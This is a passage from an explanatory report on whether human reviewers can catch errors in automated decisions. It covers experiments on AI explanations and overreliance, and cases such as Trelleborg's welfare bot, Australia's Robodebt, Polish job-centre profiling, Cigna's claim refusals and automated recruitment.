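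For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure reached 89 percent. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 percent, which is not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone.

In the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people became more likely to accept its advice in both cases. These two effects largely offset each other, so the net effect was small. In the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to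 rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with those recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Professionals did not do much better in a medical experiment. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, 12 of them with a machine-learning recommendation. A third of these recommendations were wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

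Clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations. The table gives their averages with them.

| Explanation | Recommendation correct | Recommendation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that contributed to the advice | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

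Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of contributing facts. This was significantly below the 0.357 they scored alone, but the differences between the four kinds of explanation could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the list did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, though it does not establish that the list was worse than no explanation. The clinicians' confidence in their choices hardly changed, so they would probably not have known which cases to ask a colleague about.

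### When checking costs less than doing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such results depend on how much effort checking takes. A reviewer can accept the advice, do the task herself or use the explanation to check the answer. If using the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, she has little reason to use it. For example, judging a beer review from highlighted words is hardly easier than reading the review.

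They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits was the true exit of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall somewhere.

In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path along with the suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help either, because participants had to trace the directions through the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

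In a small additional test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions. This shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but an office could rarely copy the design, because software that could mark its own mistake so precisely could usually have avoided it.

The ordinary highlighted path is more realistic, but mazes suit the theory unusually well because the explanation always exposed the error and participants needed no expertise to recognise a wall. An explanation of a benefit decision, however, may leave out the fact that makes the decision wrong.

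### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can also make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

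The figures below are for picking out the ingredient. The last column combines all three ways of slowing people down.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Slowing people down made them better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on the pictures with wrong suggestions than people without AI. Their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who saw the suggestion at once, which suggests that they also rejected a few more right suggestions. Whether review helps at all depends on this trade-off between rejecting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones.

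Only one of the three designs made people decide first, and the results did not differ significantly between designs. The experiment therefore supports some kind of pause, but not specifically having people commit to an answer. All three designs also included explanations, so Buçinca and colleagues could not tell whether the pause would have worked as well without the explanations.

The third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives some further support for deciding first. Participants priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. But nobody in that experiment saw the model first, so the comparison is with different people in the earlier experiments.

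The pause may make a system less popular. Participants found the slower designs more complex. They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, though these differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses the version its caseworkers prefer could therefore end up with the one that lets more errors through.

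Even if the caseworker had decided before seeing the system's recommendation, she would probably still have refused the kitchen assistant's claim, because the stated earnings were 1,200 and the tax record showed 2,200. The recommendation would then have made her more certain.

### Checking against something outside the system

According to the theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which fits most of these results, an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the answer. It matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning, because a system can reason exactly as described and still be wrong. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of mathematical problems that take very long to find but little time to check. Anyone can check the maze path, for example, by following it to see whether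 it crosses a wall. A quotation from a trusted source that answers a factual question is also easy to check.

Feature weights usually do not help reviewers catch errors. They show what influenced the result, but the reviewer can compare them only with her own impression of what should matter. If the weights match that impression, she may feel confirmed, and if they don't, she can often think of a reason why the system might be right.

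Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with AI always did better than either people or AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with AI also did better when they had no explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and five successes are not many. Tasks that allow verification may also be easier to share between people and AI for other reasons.

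The benefits office could give its caseworker several kinds of explanation for the kitchen assistant's score of 78. For example, if the average claim scores 20, the software might attribute 40 of the extra 58 points to the gap between the claim and the tax record.

| What the screen shows | What the caseworker can compare it with | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Gap between claim and record: +40 points" | Her own impression of what matters | That the gap raised the score |
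| "The record counts pay by the date of payment" | The law on earnings | That the rule does not fit the law |
| Payslips of 1 May and 29 May, with the periods worked | The claim and the tax record | That half of the 2,200 was for work in April |

The 40 points may accurately explain the score, but they would still draw her attention to the gap as a reason for suspicion, when she needs to find out why there is a gap. She can find the reason in the payslips, which come from the employer, not from the office's software, and contradict the use of 2,200 as the claimant's earnings for May.

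Even payslips help only if the caseworker knows what to look for. If she just adds up the two amounts, she gets 2,200 and confirms the mistaken figure. With the sentence about the date of payment, she would know to look at the periods instead. A readable rule helps the reviewer here because she can check it against the law, which she could not do with a list of weights.

No explanation can let a reviewer verify the score's prediction about whether a check will uncover an overpayment, because only the check can confirm it. Predictions about reoffending or repaying a loan have the same limit. A reviewer can verify only the facts that went into such a prediction, for example whether a past overpayment really occurred. Fok and Weld's theory therefore gives more reason to hope that explanations will help with decisions about past earnings than with decisions about future behaviour.

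### Newer experiments and reviews

The most direct recent test produced results similar to the older ones. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate without making them better at catching errors. People followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right.

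Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photos and the other on its technical data. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the experimenters had made agreement unrelated to whether the advice was correct. When the two disagreed, the display didn't change people's decisions. In the benefits office, a mismatch rule and a high score might look like two independent warnings even if both depend on the same tax record.

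Studies of medical experts are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Some of these gains may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations, because one of the review's main examples compares diagnosis with both to diagnosis with neither.

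Average accuracy can also rise for the reason it did with the used cars. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' scores on a measure that combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice. This result contrasts with the antidepressant experiment, but a combined measure can improve even if clinicians reject no more wrong advice than before. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) provides more specific counter-evidence from an experiment in which laypeople read radiology reports. Some people who had been wrong on their own moved to the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The explanation may have made them think again about the report, which they could read for themselves.

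*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues and an experiment on detecting deceptive texts to estimate how much explanations could help someone who made perfect use of them. Most of the possible benefit came from helping people get more out of the text, which could have improved their accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percent. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory if the explanations directed people to evidence they could judge, though Fok and Weld consider detecting deceptive reviews a hard task to verify.

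In the largest recent synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained itself. This does not show that explanations help people catch errors, because the analysis does not separate responses to right and wrong advice. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow a better system would produce the same result. The comparisons between kinds of experiment are also exploratory.

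Feedback may matter more than explanations. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the older experiments on people and AI and found that teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams with both explanations and feedback did better by 0.30, although this estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero. With feedback, people might learn which explanations accompany wrong answers.

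However, this comparison is also only correlational, and the figure of 0.30 does not compare teams with and without explanations. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why such a comparison matters. Participants were told after every answer whether they had been right, and they outperformed both the AI and unaided people. But those who saw only the confidence figure did just as well as those who also saw explanations.

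The newer work strengthens the case that explanations can improve experts' average accuracy, but it gives much less reason to think that a list of influential features would help a caseworker reject a wrong recommendation.

### Payslips against feature weights

The test on closed claims could settle much of this if the office also varied what caseworkers see. Every caseworker would get a recommendation, and the office would randomly assign what else each one sees: nothing, feature weights, a plain statement of the rule, the payslips, or the payslips with a note on the periods worked. Comparing the last two groups would show whether caseworkers need an explanation to use outside evidence.

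Giving feedback to half of each group, as in the original design, would also test whether explanations are useful only when caseworkers get feedback. Besides the hit rate and the false-override rate, the office would record how long caseworkers took. It should also ask them to predict the system's recommendations on new claims and to rate their trust in the system. It could then see whether the explanations that score well on prediction or trust also help caseworkers catch errors.

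The wrong recommendations should include mistyped figures, rules that misread the law, and scores that turned out wrong when somebody checked the claim. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that payslips will help caseworkers catch the first two kinds of error and that no explanation will help much with the third. Reliably distinguishing a hit rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent would require showing each group roughly 390 wrong recommendations, and more if some caseworkers are much better than others. If feature weights helped caseworkers correct as many errors as payslips did, without more false overrides, that would be strong evidence against the verification argument.

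## What scripted automation in public offices shows about readable rules

Scripted automation should be the easiest kind for a reviewer to check, because people write every rule in advance. Trelleborg, a town in southern Sweden, used one form of it, robotic process automation (RPA), to decide applications for social assistance. But simple, fixed rules can still produce serious errors, and offices may not notice them quickly. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with a rule that fits into one sentence, and it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis.

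### Trelleborg's bot, step by step

Social assistance is Sweden's last safety net, for people whose other income does not cover their needs. Trelleborg was the first municipality to automate decisions on it, in the spring of 2017. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, reconstructed the process from interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers, and tried the online application themselves:

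1. The applicant logs in and enters her household, income and expenses, such as rent and medicine. At first she did not have to send any proof, though the town normally checked one application in ten against documents. In May 2019 it began to require some documents with new applications.
2. She books a meeting, often for the next day, with a caseworker who asks what she has done to find work and agrees a plan with her.
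3. The bot logs in to the case management system as a caseworker would, copies the data from her form and transfers them to a spreadsheet, so that they can be compared with other agencies' records.
4. It checks that she has an active plan, applies the rules on income and expenses, and produces an approval, a partial approval or a refusal.
5. The platform tells her by text message and email that there is a decision, and how to appeal against a refusal.

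The town built the bot by filming a caseworker at work and having the film turned into a script.

Every welfare applicant sees a caseworker the first time, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*. After that, applicants have to reapply every month, and a bot compares their new figures with the previous month's and with data from seven agencies. If an applicant's situation has changed significantly, the bot stops and a caseworker takes over.

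Caseworkers also kept the difficult refusals. In 2017 they issued all of them, and a year later a manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that approvals were much easier to program, because a refusal can have many possible reasons and the town has to justify each one. This is a sensible division of work, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for rent, which is worse than the town losing some money on a wrong approval.

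The bot decided fewer cases than its reputation suggests. Ranerup and Henriksen's earlier article, *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, reports that in August 2017 the bot handled about 70 percent of applications with help from caseworkers and made the decision in 41 percent of those, which is about 29 percent of all applications. Later reports from the town give a similar figure, 30 percent of digital applications.

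The bot also did less to shorten waiting times. Applications used to take about a week, but by 2015, two years before the bot began processing them, 97 percent of applicants already received a decision within a day. The online form, a help desk and a simpler procedure had produced most of that improvement. The bot can decide a renewal in under a minute, but this makes little difference to an applicant who would otherwise have heard the next day.

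Staffing changed more. The number of caseworkers processing applications fell from 11 to 3, and the town moved staff towards helping people find jobs. More people left social assistance in those years, but the town had also reorganised its whole employment programme, so nobody can say how much the bot contributed. Kungsbacka adopted the model in 2018 without full automation, and 12 of its 16 social workers quit in protest. They doubted that the model was legal and feared that focusing on jobs would make them miss other family problems, such as a neglected child.

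It is harder to establish whether the bot's decisions were right. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not examine whether the decisions met the legal requirements, and they interviewed no applicants. The town's own check of one application in ten tested whether applicants had told the truth rather than whether the script worked correctly. In *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024) compared 800 cases from four other medium-sized municipalities, half from before RPA and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, above all for expenses outside the national standard, but the study found no significant link to the use of RPA. Something else had probably changed, perhaps local policy or the mix of applicants. A town that compared only its totals from before and after could easily attribute such a change to the bot by mistake.

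In a 2017 report, Trelleborg called the bot an objective decision-maker whose decisions were correct because they followed the rules. The town's project leader later argued that it had no fully automated decisions, since a caseworker judged whether each applicant was available for work. Judging availability does not check whether the bot calculated the applicant's income correctly. The law at the time let municipal committees delegate decisions to employees, and most authorities, apart from the town and its lawyers, thought this ruled out delegating them to software. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to let municipalities automate decisions.

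### The fight over the source code

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist of a trade union for social workers and other professionals, asked Trelleborg how the bot made its decisions. He was not satisfied with the answers and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman in September 2019. The town then sent him screenshots and a flow chart. Vinge said he still did not know what led to a refusal.

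Freddi Ramel, a radio journalist, asked for the source code instead. Sweden gives the public a right to see official documents, but the town replied that the code was a trade secret and not an official document. Ramel went to court. In February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled for him, finding that the supplier had developed the software for the town, that the town now owned it, and that releasing it would harm nobody.

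The town released 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Some of the rules seemed to be no longer in use. AlgorithmWatch reports that readers could slowly piece together a rough decision tree, but could not be certain what the rules did because they lacked the data and the other programs the code worked with. They also found the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, which had apparently been in the code since 2017. The town had not checked the files before releasing them.

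The logic was simple, but the script was still unreadable for practical purposes. A programmer has to spell out every click, exception and error message, and the few lines that decide whether someone gets money are hard to find among them. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book Vinge later co-edited, that rules turned into code can become too complex for simple transparency. A two-page decision table, with a guarantee that the script follows it, would have answered Vinge's question better than the files did. The guarantee would need tests, because the script could depart from a correct table.

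### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt had the opposite problem. Its central rule was short enough for anyone to follow, and it was wrong.

Australian unemployment benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office held only a total from each employer for whatever period the employer had entered, often the whole year. The department that ran the welfare agency, Centrelink, divided the total by the number of fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software calculated an overpayment.

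In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. The real rates were slightly different. She earns $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 across 26 fortnights.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
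|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
| Earnings according to the average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | 500 |
| Benefit due by law | None | 500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None | 50 |

She correctly reported zero earnings while she was on benefit. Averaging made it appear that she had hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight and owed 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. The department could also add a 10 percent recovery fee, bringing the demand to 6,435 dollars.

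Someone who really earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and reported nothing would have the same annual total of 26,000 dollars, and would owe a real debt. No calculation based on the annual total alone can distinguish the two cases. If her employer had recorded the right dates for the job, the software would have spread the money over 13 fortnights and calculated no debt. But correct dates do not help a casual worker whose hours change from week to week.

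### The missing phone call to the employer

The department had compared welfare records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Its compliance officers looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask the employer for pay records before raising a debt. From 2015 the government automated most of this work, and in 2016 it put the process online. Software selected the mismatch, sent the letter and calculated the debt, and by the end of 2016 the department was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

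The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income on a website. Those who disagreed had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. If they did not answer or could not find the records, the software used the average. Some people never answered because the letter had gone to an old address.

When income records conflicted with what a claimant had declared, the government under Robodebt presented an average and made the claimant prove that she owed nothing. The law required the government to establish the debt itself. EDPS guidance recommends that automated benefits systems alert a person to such a conflict and hand over the case where necessary. Trelleborg's bot similarly stopped when an applicant's circumstances changed significantly.

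### What the Royal Commission found

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court had already established in 2021 that the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that the scheme had cost about 971 million dollars and saved about 406 million.

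The error was no secret inside the government. The main warnings came in this order:

| Date | Source of the warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal went to cabinet without this warning |
| From March 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt | The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings stayed unpublished |
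| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and its letters | The department improved the letters and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice called averaging unlawful | The department never asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government gave up debts based only on averages in November |

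The Ombudsman did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and the commission found that officials had misled his office. A government appeal might have produced a binding judgment in 2017, but the government accepted each defeat, so the decisions affected only the people who had appealed. In November 2019 it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, shortly after it stopped relying on averages alone.

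In 2020 the government announced that it would repay the money. A class action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added 112 million dollars and confirmed that the government would drop the debts it had not yet collected. After the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars.

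The commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Departments would have to explain in plain language that they use automation, offer a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle. In October 2024 it replaced the appeals tribunal with a new one that has a special panel for important cases, and that November it began consulting on the framework.

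### Why a careful reviewer would have confirmed the debt

Suppose the department had made a reviewer check every debt notice against the rule. For the woman in the example, the reviewer would have found 26,000 dollars in the tax record, divided it by 26, compared the resulting 1,000 with the reported zero, and multiplied 450 by 13. Every step would have been correct, so the reviewer would have approved the notice with more confidence than before. However careful she was, she would never have caught this error.

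The mistake was in the decision frame. The software estimated the woman's fortnightly earnings as if her pay had been even, but the law required the amount she actually earned. Like the benefits office that counted April's wages as May's, the department used a convenient number instead of the legal one. Trelleborg's claim that its decisions were correct because they followed the rules would have been just as true of Robodebt.

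Bringing the compliance officers back would not have been enough, because officers had sometimes used averages before Robodebt too. The protection came from officers asking the employer when the person had worked. A department that kept the officers but took away the pay records would have raised nearly the same debts, even with human oversight.

### How scripts break

Other failures are specific to RPA, because a bot works through screens made for people. It finds a field by a label in the program's code or by how the screen looks. If a supplier's update removes the field, the bot stops, cases pile up, and somebody notices within hours. It is worse if the bot reads the wrong field. If an update puts net pay where gross pay used to be, the bot may copy 1,200 instead of 1,500 in case after case, with no error message. An office can catch this by running a few invented cases with known answers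 through the bot every morning.

Rules also go out of date. Benefit rates usually change every year, and somebody has to update the script on the right day. If nobody does, the bot keeps paying last year's amount. Old rules left in the files, as in Trelleborg's, add another risk, because a programmer may update the wrong copy and leave the bot's behaviour unchanged.

An office may also lose the knowledge it needs to notice a script's mistakes. Another Swedish municipality wanted to automate applications for the safety alarms that elderly people wear in case they fall. It found that nobody had written down in detail how its case officers worked, so they had to reconstruct the process in workshops. Anything they forgot to mention would be missing from the script. When an office goes from eleven caseworkers to three, fewer people remember how to handle unusual cases.

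A bot also repeats its mistakes quickly. Georgia's 150 copies of RenewalBOT could process about 14,400 cases a day, so a fault that went unnoticed for a week could affect about 100,000 cases, if there were that many to process. A caseworker who misunderstood the same rule might get 40 cases wrong in the same week.

Repetition makes a script's error easier to find, because even a small sample of cases will probably contain it. If a fault affects 3 percent of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected case. But the reviewer has to compare the sampled cases with payslips and the law, not with the script.

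Errors caused by a readable rule are also easier to correct. Australia could identify the debts that were based on averages and refund them in bulk, which would have been impossible for 433,000 separate misjudgements by officers.

### The case for readable rules after Robodebt

Defenders of readable rules can answer that Robodebt supports their case. Its victims could show the mistake with a payslip and a calculator, journalists could explain it in a paragraph, and tribunal members could rule on it without seeing any code. Newspapers were covering it widely within months of the full launch in September 2016. If an opaque model trained on old cases had been used instead, it might have flagged the same people, but they could have learned only that the model had classified them as a risk.

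This is largely convincing about finding the fault, but two things weaken it. A debt notice has to state a sum, and calculating one takes a rule of some kind, so an opaque model could have replaced only the choice of whom to pursue. Also, although the rule was simple, the public had to work it out because the department's early letters did not explain the averaging properly. Publishing the rule, the approach Finland relies on, would have helped.

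Opaque systems are sometimes shut down too. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that searched linked government data for possible benefit fraud. The state had kept the risk model secret, and the judges objected that nobody could check it. They did not need to find an error in it. However, people cannot learn from such a ruling whether the system wrongly flagged them.

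Robodebt is weaker support for the idea that visible errors are soon corrected. The press, the tribunal and the Ombudsman had all raised the alarm by April 2017, but averaging continued until November 2019, when the prospect of losing in court ended it. Robodebt fits well with Vinge and Fjaestad's view that most AI scandals have not really been about technology, and that the explanation lies with the institutions that managed it.

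A related Australian error lasted far longer. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, Centrelink's staff divided the pay evenly by day without establishing when the person had earned it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in 2023 that this practice was unlawful and had continued from at least 2003 until December 2020. Any official could read the instruction, and hundreds must have done so. But the errors were small and went in both directions, and few people complain about a difference of 30 dollars. Whether anyone catches such an error may depend more on how visible the damage is than on how readable the rule is.

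### Measuring how long an error lasts

Researchers testing whether readable rules help end errors sooner would have to measure two periods separately. They would need to know how long after the first wrong decision somebody outside the office documents the fault, and how long the office then takes to stop making it. With Robodebt, the fault was documented about three months after the full launch, and it continued for almost three more years. Readable rules could plausibly make a fault much quicker to document but hardly change how long the office takes to stop making it.

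Ombudsmen, courts and audit offices have records of many such errors. A researcher could collect them and compare systems that use published rules, unpublished rules or learned models, taking into account how many people each error affected and how much it cost them. But the collection would contain only errors that somebody found. If faults in opaque models are hard to find, the worst cases will be missing, and the models will look better than they are.

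An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could build the averaging mistake into a short rule, into a script as long as Trelleborg's, and into a model trained on the resulting decisions. They would then give teams of journalists, welfare lawyers and caseworkers the kinds of material such people get in practice. One group of teams would get some refusal letters, another a plain statement of the rule, and a third the full code or access to the model. The researchers would record how many teams found the mistake and how long it took. If teams with only the letters did as well as teams with the rule, publication would matter less than its supporters think.

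The second period is harder to study because no experiment can reproduce a minister's unwillingness to learn about errors. If a country phased in a requirement for agencies to publish their rules, researchers could compare how quickly agencies corrected known errors before and after the requirement applied to them. Agencies that still took three years to correct errors after publishing their rules would need another measure, such as a deadline for responding to a tribunal's ruling or a duty to suspend the rule while a court considers it.

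## Whether organisations give reviewers the time and authority to disagree

Even when an office publishes every rule, its caseworkers can be unable to question a result because they have 60 files to clear by evening or a manager who dislikes overrides. The legal definitions of meaningful review require reviewers to have authority and pay attention to the relevant data. Whether they have that authority and enough time to examine the data depends mostly on their employer.

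### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the procedure. A clerk recorded 8 facts, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work, then interviewed the person at the computer to complete a set of 24. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options.

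About two thirds of people got the second profile, which gave access to most kinds of support. Around 30 percent, including people with chronic illness, disability or addiction, got the third, and in practice job centres offered them little. Jobseekers had no right to demand that a person reconsider their profile, so they depended heavily on the clerk.

The system was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse its result. Early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reason was that they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks also had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.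 They had to answer personally for any profile they changed, but could blame the computer if they accepted a wrong one.

Clerks probably disagreed with the system more often than the override rate suggests. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted it changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but hesitated to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the jobseeker's expectations, although many treated the computer's decision as final. A clerk who knew the scoring could have changed a profile by picking a different obstacle from the list of 22, and the new profile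 would have appeared in the statistics as an accepted result.

Earlier research mostly attributed such deference to the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same job centres, also finds causes in policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a course on automation bias would not have helped a clerk whose manager had banned overrides.

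The system ended for a different reason. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Their investigation drew on internal documents and accounts from former executives. Software called PXDX compared the diagnosis with the treatment and picked out claims to refuse, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

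A former official who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told Becker's, a trade publication, that it "categorically" disagreed with this account, and described the process as a way to speed up payment of routine, low-cost screenings. It said the tool automatically pays claims that carry the correct diagnosis codes. The dispute, however, is about the claims the tool did not pay and what the doctors' signatures on those refusals meant.

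Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in the federal court for eastern California. According to The Hospitalist, they accuse Cigna of breaking state insurance rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side. An average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong. A correct rule could have produced correct refusals even if the doctors only signed them.

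Cigna also timed decisions that doctors made one by one. Dashboards from early 2022, described in a 2024 follow-up that the doctors' campaign group PNHP republished, list four minutes for approving a treatment in advance, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases well in four minutes. She told ProPublica that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right, and that denying cases was "how you hit your numbers."

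Day's account describes an incentive as well as a shortage of time. If refusing a request takes less work than approving it, a doctor who falls behind has a reason to refuse. A target based only on the number of cases therefore favours the quicker answer. Robodebt's staff worked under similar pressure, since their targets rewarded issuing more debt notices.

### Recruiters who believed they were deciding

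Employers may also be wrong about their own procedures. Between 2025 and early 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how about 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. Its report *Meaningful human involvement* says that most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went on to the next stage. But the evidence indicated that many rejections were solely automated.

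The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. She reads the green candidates' answers carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO considers the decisions about the green candidates human and those about the red candidates automated.

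Managers have an understandable reason for working this way. If 400 people apply and a fair reading takes three minutes, reading them all takes 20 hours. The manager runs out of time before reaching the low scores, so the candidates whom a wrong score harms most get the least review. The employer will hardly ever hear about such a mistake, just as a lender hardly ever learns that it turned away a good borrower.

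The regulator lets employers either arrange meaningful human involvement for every candidate, or accept that they automate rejections and provide the legal safeguards, including the right to human intervention. The second option may protect a rejected candidate better than a cursory human review, because she at least learns that she can ask for a person to look at her case. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

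### Loan officers with room to decide

German banks seem to give their staff more freedom. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, financial researchers, and staff of SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

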